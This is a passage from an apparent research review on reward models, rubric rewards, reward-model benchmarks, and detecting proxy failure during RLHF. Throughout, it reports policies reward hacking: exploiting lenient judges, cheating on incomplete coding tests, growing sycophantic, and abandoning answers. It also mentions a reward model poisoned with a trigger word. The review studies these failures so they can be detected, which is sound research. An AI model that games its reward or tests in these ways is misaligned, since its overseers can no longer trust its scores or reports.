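Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks of labelled answers, and that running it more times could help more than using a larger model. Their baselines suggest that neither scalar reward models nor ordinary model judges are better at everything. Across four benchmarks, a scalar model averaged 68.6 and a model judge of the same size averaged 67.8, but the scalar model was 8 points ahead on one benchmark and 7 points behind on another.

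Written principles don't by themselves make a model judge more accurate. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. It rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to the correct verdict. They used the correct answers to select those principles, so 77.8% probably overstates the accuracy that better principles would achieve on new questions.

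### When the judge credits what isn't there

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to what they call compression. A proxy reduces a complicated goal to a simpler signal, so it gives the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about. Training then moves the policy towards whichever of those answers are easiest to produce. The idea is hard to test because one can describe almost any failure afterwards as lost information. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes it more specific by separating requirements the evaluator omits from those it assesses incorrectly. Wahi also notes that compression need not cause hacking, since a single number can preserve everything a particular task requires.

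In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. To study incorrect assessments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then marked the policy's answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's marks and the training judge's came from the judge.

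On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B about 5%. At regular points during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
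| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the marks the policy had gained were therefore undeserved. As with reward models, the judge's error rate on ordinary answers did not reliably predict its errors during training. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

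Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer had implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent many of the errors in the first group.

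Improvement can be partly real even when the judge gives undeserved marks. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues' gains on the same benchmark are probably real to some extent, but continued training with a weak judge could erode them.

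A policy can exploit a judge without further training. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process rewrote the prompt for a model that looks for defects. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, which raised the share of the model's explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

### When the rubric leaves something out

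Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would have given the dangerous bicarbonate dose the higher reward. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure by asking the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the policy before that training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier policy on 78% when it judged the answers without them.

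The panel also rated the answers on 7-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubric weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which is worth roughly 13 points of reward. Answers met about 50% of the avoidance criteria, so failing all of them would have lowered the reward by only about 4 points.

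Listing what an answer should include is much easier than foreseeing all the ways it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score, and suspected that the model-written pitfalls were too vague. In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added to every checklist a general criterion requiring a direct response without irrelevant material.

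Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, and their explanation rests on correlations. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in clinical consultations. Judging without a rubric, one model judge preferred the untrained policy in about two-thirds of pairs, and another did so in nearly all of them. The trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained one. In dialogue and writing, however, both judges preferred the trained policy, and in science they disagreed. Whether rubric training makes answers worse therefore seems to depend on what the criteria cover.

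These verdicts came from models, which may penalize length more than a patient would. The loss of conciseness might matter little to someone who wants a thorough answer, but the decline in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show what can happen to a policy when the reward omits the main requirement. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a formula rather than a judge to reward citations, legal jargon and length. The reward did not depend on whether the response gave the correct answer, or any answer at all.

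Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving readable answers. It gave one 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. When it did give a readable answer, its accuracy rose from 56% to 66%, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention and offer a proof that avoiding an answer is optimal. The proof assumes that the text can be just as long and have just as many citations without an answer as with one. But then a long essay earns the same reward whether or not it ends with "Answer: Yes", so the policy gains nothing by dropping that line.

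A simpler explanation is that the answers were cut off. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the software stopped each response at 256 tokens, or about 193 words on average. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, so a response that hit the limit would be cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish truncation from a learned reluctance to answer, and that they could do so by testing with a higher limit. They also ran the training only once. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding appearances can ruin a model's usefulness, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model learned to avoid committing itself.

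### Requirements that other marks can't buy back

In a weighted average, enough minor virtues can make up for a serious fault. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, tried to prevent this in a search assistant for the Chinese platform RedNote. They treated factual grounding, basic quality and format as minimum requirements, and multiplied the score for these by a weighted average of the other criteria:

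$$R=\exp\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j s'_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here s_i is the score from 0 to 1 on each of the m minimum requirements, s′_j is the score on each of the others, and δ is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the safe bicarbonate dose is the only minimum requirement and δ is 0.01, answer A's reward falls to less than 1%, while answer B's is 37%.

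The protection weakens as the list of minimum requirements grows, because the first factor is an average. With ten requirements, an answer that completely fails one and meets the other nine keeps 63% of its reward. A developer who wants a strict gate would need to use the lowest score instead of the average, or keep the list very short.

Other researchers change the criteria or the mix of rewards. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which rubrics for open-ended questions worked best when combined with automatic checks on questions with definite answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks both the reward on the training criteria and a stronger judge's score on new tasks, to make sure that a remedy isn't just slowing training down.

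### Checks with people

Most of this evidence comes from models judging models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. This supports the panel's use of rubrics, but it doesn't show that people would share the panel's preference for the untrained policy when no rubric is involved.

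To calibrate their judges, Wu and colleagues had one group of annotators score answers without help and another score them with access to the judge's reasoning and evidence. Senior experts resolved the cases on which the groups differed. Comparing the two groups makes it possible to notice when annotators are adopting the judge's opinion.

Wu and colleagues then released the trained assistant to some RedNote users and compared it with the existing one. The "valid consumption rate", a measure of useful engagement, rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which people searched again fell by 2.81%. These results are encouraging, but a confident wrong answer can also stop someone from searching again. The test also compared two whole systems, so the researchers can't attribute the improvement to the minimum requirements or any other part of the reward.

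### Criteria or preferences as the target

The case for criteria is also philosophical. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences represent human values poorly, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role and agreed by the people affected. For example, a patient may prefer to hear that a lump is harmless, but a doctor's role is to say that it needs a biopsy. A written criterion can require a model to recommend the biopsy even if patients' labels might reward reassurance.

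Written criteria still depend on someone's preferences. Language models wrote Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, but the researchers decided that an essential criterion should count about 1.4 times as much as an important one. Experts set the weights for RedNote's assistant. In the bicarbonate example, two people who gave the dose weights of 1 and 3 would train the policy towards opposite answers. Disagreements that a reward model hides by pooling labels therefore reappear as disagreements about weights.

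The rules people endorse can differ from the choices they make between two answers. Someone may choose the more flattering answer when tired and still endorse a rule against flattery. Written criteria let a developer train on the rule. This is an advantage over preference labels if the people affected had a say in writing the criteria, which they don't when a language model writes them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that some values can't be measured on a common scale. This objection applies to rubric rewards too, because they combine all the criteria into one number, which sets a rate at which an answer can trade safety for detail. Explicit weights at least let other people see that rate and dispute it. In Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version, the judge combined the criteria itself, so nobody had written the rate down.

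## Benchmarks: does accuracy on fixed pairs predict training results?

Training a policy against a reward model can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. A benchmark gives developers a cheap way to check how good a reward model is before they start. It consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a record of which answer is best. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the best answer gets the highest score.

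Accuracy on fixed pairs measures how well a reward model fits preferences between answers that someone chose in advance. To learn whether it also predicts training results, researchers have to train policies against many reward models and compare the outcomes with the benchmark scores.

### How the main benchmarks differ

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its labelled pairs came from public datasets on ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of its prompts came from tests that developers also use on finished policies, so a reward model could do well on both partly because its developers had already seen the questions.

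RM-Bench, also from 2024, takes prompts from RewardBench and varies the style and length of the answers. Its results for each style are more useful than the average. The smallest Skywork reward model averaged 74%, but its accuracy was 35 points higher when style favoured the correct answer than when it favoured the wrong one.

LMArena built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from 16,038 votes by visitors to its Chatbot Arena site and 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check. The two parts sometimes favour different reward models. On the harder prompts in the voting data, a rule based only on length agreed with 59.8% of votes, slightly more than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model (59.3%). On the checkable questions, the length rule scored 46% and Nvidia's model 61%. Votes record what people like, including long answers, while the checkable questions cover only tasks with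 a correct answer.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has more than 18,000 pairs, covering 37 situations that call for helpfulness and 12 that call for harmlessness. GPT-4 scored the answers. In a sample, it agreed with human annotators on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o came first overall, perhaps partly because it is similar to GPT-4, which supplied the labels.

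RMB also tests reward models on lists, where the best answer must score higher than every other answer. GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of the lists. We should expect a drop of about this size, because a model that gets 81.5% of independent comparisons right will get two in a row right 66% of the time.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the benchmark, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. How the researchers established the correct answer depends on the subject:

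- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, a program checks each answer.
- For mathematics, several models vote on the solution, and the researchers then check every example by hand.
- For factual questions, two language models must agree on which answer is accurate.
- For safety, the researchers check by hand which answers properly refuse a harmful request.
- For focus, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.

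A sixth part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version of RewardBench 2 to test model judges that were recent at the start of 2026. This version splits each prompt into three pairs and leaves out the questions with several good answers. Guessing would score 50% on it, so the results aren't comparable with ordinary RewardBench 2 scores. The chat version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 93.4%, followed by the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 93.1%.

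### Similar policies from very different scores

Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests before reinforcement learning. They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers from the starting policy. This evaluation used a different mix of tests, so the last two columns of the table are not on the same scale.

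| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, built on Tulu models | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately bad, built on Tulu models | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, but with labels for other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

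Among the nine competent Tulu-based reward models, benchmark scores did not predict which would train the best policy. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, and the lowest-scoring model produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. The correlation between benchmark score and training result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine policies and such small differences.

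Adding the three deliberately bad reward models raises the correlation to 0.88. Across all 17 models it is 0.72, but among the 14 that weren't deliberately bad it is −0.72, because the Llama-based reward models scored highest and trained the policy poorly. A benchmark can therefore show a high correlation because it identifies terrible reward models, even if it can't rank the ones a developer would consider using.

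A different benchmark would not have changed the results much. Malik and colleagues also tested the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and scores on these benchmarks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97.

The nine policies may also differ more in practice than these results show. Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version of each policy across several training settings, so a reward model that led to a collapse late in training could get the same result as one that stayed reliable. The preference data may also have limited the scores, since a policy trained directly on them with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with similar accuracy can still produce different policies. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of four reward models, two differed by 2 points in accuracy, but their policies differed by 22 points in wins.

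### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This best-of-n selection is almost exactly the benchmark's task, which is to pick the best of a few ordinary answers. The answers come from an unchanged policy, and selecting one of 16 shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats.

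Reinforcement learning soon produces answers unlike those in the benchmark, and it also depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores.

Even the 0.87 might not apply to stronger policies. Malik and colleagues generated the answers with a weaker policy because, when they tried several stronger ones, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

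The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but training against them barely improved the policy. One of them was trained on the same labels as several of the Tulu-based models and still produced a policy 3 to 4 points worse, so the model it was built on is a more likely cause of the gap than the labels.

Malik and colleagues did not establish why this matters, but they found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models do. This could push a policy in an unhelpful direction. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. The two kinds of model are also more closely related than they may seem, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model. The experiment included no reward model from an unrelated family, because using one that splits text into tokens differently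 would have been complicated.

The mismatch doesn't always do harm. Skywork's newer reward model improved both a Llama policy and a Qwen policy, and it can't have been built on both, so at least one pairing was mismatched. A mismatch is a reason to run a trial rather than reject a reward model outright.

### How the test answers change the correlation

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a better test set would predict training results more accurately. They trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the others as proxies. Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A rank correlation compares only the order of the results and is 1 if the two orders are identical.

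If a proxy's errors were purely random, accuracy would reveal almost everything a developer needs to know. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. The equations of Wen and colleagues then simplify so that, for an accuracy of a on randomly chosen pairs, the share of any gain in score that is real is

$$\cos^2(\pi a)$$

This share is 35% at an accuracy of 70%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. In the experiments, however, proxies with similar accuracy behaved quite differently. With one gold model, the true reward hardly fell as optimization increased, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Accuracy measures how often a proxy is wrong, but not whether its mistakes are random or all favour the same kind of answer.

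Wen and colleagues then changed the test set in several ways:

| Change to the test set | Effect on the correlation with best-of-n | Effect on the correlation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers per prompt instead of two | Rose from 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.68 on most measures | Rose from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 on most measures |
| All answers from the starting policy | 0.64, compared with 0.75 on the original pairs | 0.65, compared with 0.61 on the original pairs |
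| Pairs chosen by the quality of their answers | Highest when a middling answer competed with a poor one | Highest when a very good answer competed with a middling one |

More answers per prompt improved the prediction slightly. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers to existing prompts was generally better than adding new prompts. But for a fixed number of comparisons by imperfect labelers, the extra answers improved the prediction only for best-of-n.

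Taking all the answers from the starting policy did not reliably help the test predict training results. This may not count against testing on the policy's own answers, because the test left out the better or stranger ones that the policy writes as reinforcement learning changes it. The results for answer quality suggest that a test for reinforcement learning should include the kind of high-quality answers that the policy will write later.

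The ten reward models differed only in how many labels the researchers had reversed at random. Real reward models also differ in their biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers, so accuracy probably predicts training results less well in practice than it did here.

### Results judged by visitors to Chatbot Arena

LMArena compared reward models' benchmark scores with people's opinions of the policies trained using them. It used each of nine reward models to select preferred answers from 128,000 that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had generated for 8,000 prompts. It then trained a copy of Llama on each set of selections with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside some models without this training. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had generated each answer.

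Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though the differences were within the margin of error. The best policy led the worst by 44 points on the Arena scale, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two. The choice of reward model therefore made a small difference, which would take many votes to detect.

Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of these results. The highest correlation, 0.80, came from judging each reward model by the kinds of prompts on which it did worst. LMArena suggests that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, so a good average is not enough. This is plausible, but with nine policies the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. LMArena also tried several measures and ways of combining categories, so the highest correlation is likely to be an overestimate.

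A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots predicted almost nothing about training results. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked 20 chatbots on hard prompts in nearly the same order as voters did, but it agreed with only 57% of the individual votes. The policy trained on its choices was no better than the untrained model. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels out random errors on single answers, but training depends on the individual comparisons.

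### Grading the judge's reasons

A model judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of two answers to someone who froze during a presentation, one sympathetic with bullet points and the other clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points gets full marks on an ordinary benchmark, but a policy trained with that judge as its reward could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

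To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for the correct verdict in each pair. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, it based these reasons on human annotators' comments. Gemini then checked whether a judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference as the reference. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

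Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%. But when they chose correctly, Qwen3-14B gave the wrong reasons 40% of the time and RRM-32B 59% of the time. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Across all the trained policies, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the final result, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. These figures appear to rest on only seven policies, and the collapsed run accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity also stays ahead on the other two benchmarks, by 0.81 to 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 to 0.65 on PPE. Grading reasons may therefore be useful, especially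 for spotting a judge that will cause a collapse, but the evidence for a large general advantage is weak.

A training experiment by Lai and colleagues provides some further support. They trained one set of judges to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts with matching reasons. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 when the judge had learned from verdicts alone and to 61.7 when it had also learned from reasons. The gap was similar with 8-billion-parameter judges. However, the second set also learned from Gemini's explanations of each label, so part of the gain could come from this extra information rather than from more honest or relevant reasons.

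The method also depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference reasons and graded the explanations. People agreed well with its grading in a check of 53 examples. But for most datasets Gemini was told the correct label and asked to justify it, so its reasons may not be the original labeler's.

### Testing for personal preferences

An answer can be good in general and still not suit the person who asked. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions that came with a list of what the user wanted to know. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though those that avoided the criteria scored somewhat lower. On the personal criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged almost 5 out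 of 5 and the others about 1.5.

In the main test, reward models were given neither the user's history nor the criteria, so they could only rely on what people generally like. The best one was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. A model that was given the criteria scored 98% to 99%. The lower scores therefore mostly reflect missing information, and don't show that reward models can't apply a personal preference they are given.

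The data from Ma and colleagues don't support their claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts training results. They trained a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters against six reward models and had a language model judge the results. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged results was 0.37 after reinforcement learning and 0.26 for best-of-n. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

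The benchmark identified the reward model that produced the best policy, but the reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second best. The correlation is imprecise because it compares only six policies, although the benchmark scores are precise because, as Ma and colleagues point out, each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs.

### How much evidence each correlation rests on

| Study | Measure on the benchmark | Trained policies | Judge of the policies | Correlation with training results |
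|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Average score | 17 | Nine standard tests | 0.72 overall, −0.26 among nine competent reward models |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy | 10 | Other reward models | 0.61 (rank) |
| LMArena | Accuracy on the weakest categories | 9 | 12,190 human votes | 0.80 |
| Lai and colleagues | Correct verdicts with correct reasons | 7 | Eight standard tests | 0.95, or 0.90 without the collapsed policy |
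| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy | 6 | A language model | 0.37 (rank) |

The studies used different policies, training methods and judges, so the sizes of their correlations can't be compared directly. Only LMArena had people judge the trained policies. It trained them with DPO on answers from the starting policy, which puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than long reinforcement learning does. Zhou and colleagues report that RMB scores correlate with best-of-n results, but that comparison involved no trained policies.

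### Testing a reward model before training

These results suggest a test that costs more than running a public benchmark but much less than a full training run:

1. Collect prompts like those the policy will see in training, and four or five answers to each. Take some answers from the current policy, and others from a large best-of-n sample or an earlier training run, so that the test includes the answers that optimization tends to produce. People or a program should decide which answers are best, without seeing the reward model's scores.
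2. Include pairs in which both answers have the same style, and pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Report the results separately.
3. Report accuracy for each kind of prompt and, where labels record who supplied them, for each group of people. Small groups need caution. With 160 prompts, the number RewardBench 2 has for precise instructions, the margin of error is 7 or 8 points. With 1,000 it is about 3.
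4. Train a small policy against each of the most promising reward models, using the same base model and method as the planned run. Continue past the point where quality seems to peak, and keep the last version as well as the best one.
5. Have people who supplied none of the labels compare the trained policies with the starting policy. If a policy truly wins 56% of comparisons, about 540 votes give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

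The evidence for these steps is uneven. Wen and colleagues found only a small benefit from extra answers, and no study has tested the whole procedure. The trial run matters most because only it tests the reward model against a policy trained to raise its score. It can still miss failures that appear only with a larger policy or longer training.

A high benchmark score is a good reason to include a reward model in a trial run or to use it to choose among a few answers like those in the benchmark, but not to prefer it to another competent reward model for reinforcement learning or to train against it for longer. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and data, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

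## Tests of methods for detecting a failing proxy

A trial run can miss some failures, so developers also need to detect failures during training. They can't do this from the training curve, because training raises the proxy's score whether or not the answers improve.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. The pass rate on those tests climbed to 86%, so a developer who saw only that result would have had no reason to stop training. On a complete set of tests, the pass rate peaked at 49% after about 100 steps, then fell to 12%.

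The shape of the proxy score's curve is also an unreliable sign of failure. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of reward hacking. When the policy learned to write longer answers, true performance peaked early and declined while the proxy score kept rising. With sycophancy, the two rose together for much of the run before diverging. When the policy learned to cheat on coding tests, the proxy score jumped as true performance collapsed, but a real improvement in coding could also cause a jump.

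A detector needs information that the score leaves out. One possible source is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, though this misses any mistake that all the models share. To judge a detector, developers need its detection rate (the share of failures it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers it flags).

### Fresh human comparisons

The most direct check is to have people compare the current policy's answers with the starting policy's at intervals during training. Suppose people are known to prefer the current policy 60% of the time, and further training lowers this to 55%. For an 80% chance of noticing the fall, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the developer needs about 760 independent comparisons:

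$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.60\times0.40}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.60-0.55}\right)^2\approx 760$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the detection rate. At $0.50 per label, the check costs $380, and at the pace of Skywork's annotators it would take one or two working days. Detecting a fall to 50% would take only about 190 comparisons.

In practice, the developer will need more comparisons. If the 60% is itself an estimate from an earlier check, each of the two checks needs about 1,530. Repeating the check also makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. To bring that down to 5%, each check would need about 1,290 comparisons, even if the 60% were known exactly. All ten would then cost about $6,450, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run, so the delay may matter more than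 the price.

An average win rate can also hide a serious but rare failure. If the policy starts to lose every comparison on 1% of prompts, its win rate falls by only 0.6 points, and detecting that drop would take about 52,000 comparisons. People can't report errors they don't see, as Wen and colleagues found in experiments on misleading answers. Spot checks therefore work best if some of the prompts have answers that an expert or a program can verify.

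### Disagreement between the proxy and the policy

A developer could get more from each human judgment by choosing which answers to review. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for answers that the reward model scores highly but the starting policy considers unlikely, or the reverse. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a conflict score:

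$$c(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations across the answers to that prompt. An answer whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log probability is 1 standard deviation below has a conflict score of 3. The method selects a prompt for review if the average conflict score of its answers is above a threshold and the reward model and policy rank those answers differently.

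The strictest threshold in the main experiments was 1.6, which is very demanding. If rewards and log probabilities are normally distributed, the average conflict score is about 1.13 when they are unrelated and 1.60 when one exactly reverses the other.

In the safety experiment, the policy and the reward model were trained on different categories of harm, with one in common. Liu and colleagues refined the reward model with labels for the selected answers, then trained the policy against it. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen answers. A separate model scored the trained policies for harm, where lower scores were safer. Without any review, the policy scored 3.92.

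| Conflict threshold | Harm score after reviewing random answers | Harm score after reviewing high-conflict answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |

Reviewing high-conflict answers worked better than reviewing random ones at every threshold. Liu and colleagues also treat the improvement at higher thresholds as evidence that more extreme conflicts are more informative. But results from reviewing random answers also improved, by nearly 3 points, even though the threshold determined only how many were chosen, so something other than conflict must explain much of the trend.

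The labels in the table came from the same model that scored the trained policies. Labels from GPT-4o gave an even safer policy at the strictest threshold (−3.53), so this overlap doesn't explain the benefit. However, none of the labels came from people. The experiment also measured how much training improved, rather than how many of the flagged answers were faulty, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

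Some false alarms are likely. The log probability of a whole answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer, so a good long answer can look like a conflict. A useful reward model must also disagree with the policy sometimes, or the policy could not learn from it. A conflict is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it does not prove an error.

The method can also miss serious failures. Liu and colleagues treat agreement as low-risk because they assume the starting policy is strong, but if both models have learned to favour confident answers, they will agree on answers that are confident but wrong.

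### Unusual activity inside the reward model

Before a reward model produces its single score, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Two answers can have the same score but very different activations.

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to detect overoptimization from a reward model's activations. It trains the reward model to compress its activations, keeping what helps to predict preferences and discarding the rest. An outlier index then measures how far the policy's answers have moved from ordinary ones in the compressed space. Beigi and colleagues explain that such methods treat these deviations as a sign of overoptimization. The methods don't need labelled examples of failure, but they may flag answers that are unusually good and will miss bad answers of a familiar kind.

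In the auditing study, Beigi and colleagues tested InfoRM as a reward model rather than as a way to detect failures, so the test provides little evidence of how well the outlier index detects them. Compared with ordinary RLHF, InfoRM reduced sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B from 68% to 44%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 79 to 65.

A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, gives a more detailed view by translating activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used one to find rankings that change when they shouldn't. The researchers took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly and altered the wording until the ranking reversed. In one method, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most influenced the score. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement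 to the worse one.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing reversed 41% of the rankings that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model had gotten right, and the added phrases reversed 36%. The second figure may overstate the problem, because a person might also think less of an answer that ended with a warning that it could be misleading.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish the reversed pairs from the originals. It was right about 95% of the time for paraphrases and 94% for added phrases when it used the autoencoder's features, but only 51% and 69% when it used the raw activations. The features also gave 93% accuracy, compared with 54% for the raw activations, in detecting a reward model deliberately poisoned so that its rankings reversed when the prompt contained a trigger word.

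These are good results for known kinds of alteration. But the classifier compared altered text with untouched text, so it may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. A stricter test would include paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged. The experiments also used fixed pairs of answers, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves monitoring a policy during training to future work.

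Unstable rankings were easier to detect than to repair. For the same Skywork model, the better of two repair methods corrected 81% of the rankings reversed by added phrases, but only 30% of those reversed by paraphrases.

### A second model that searches for undeserved scores

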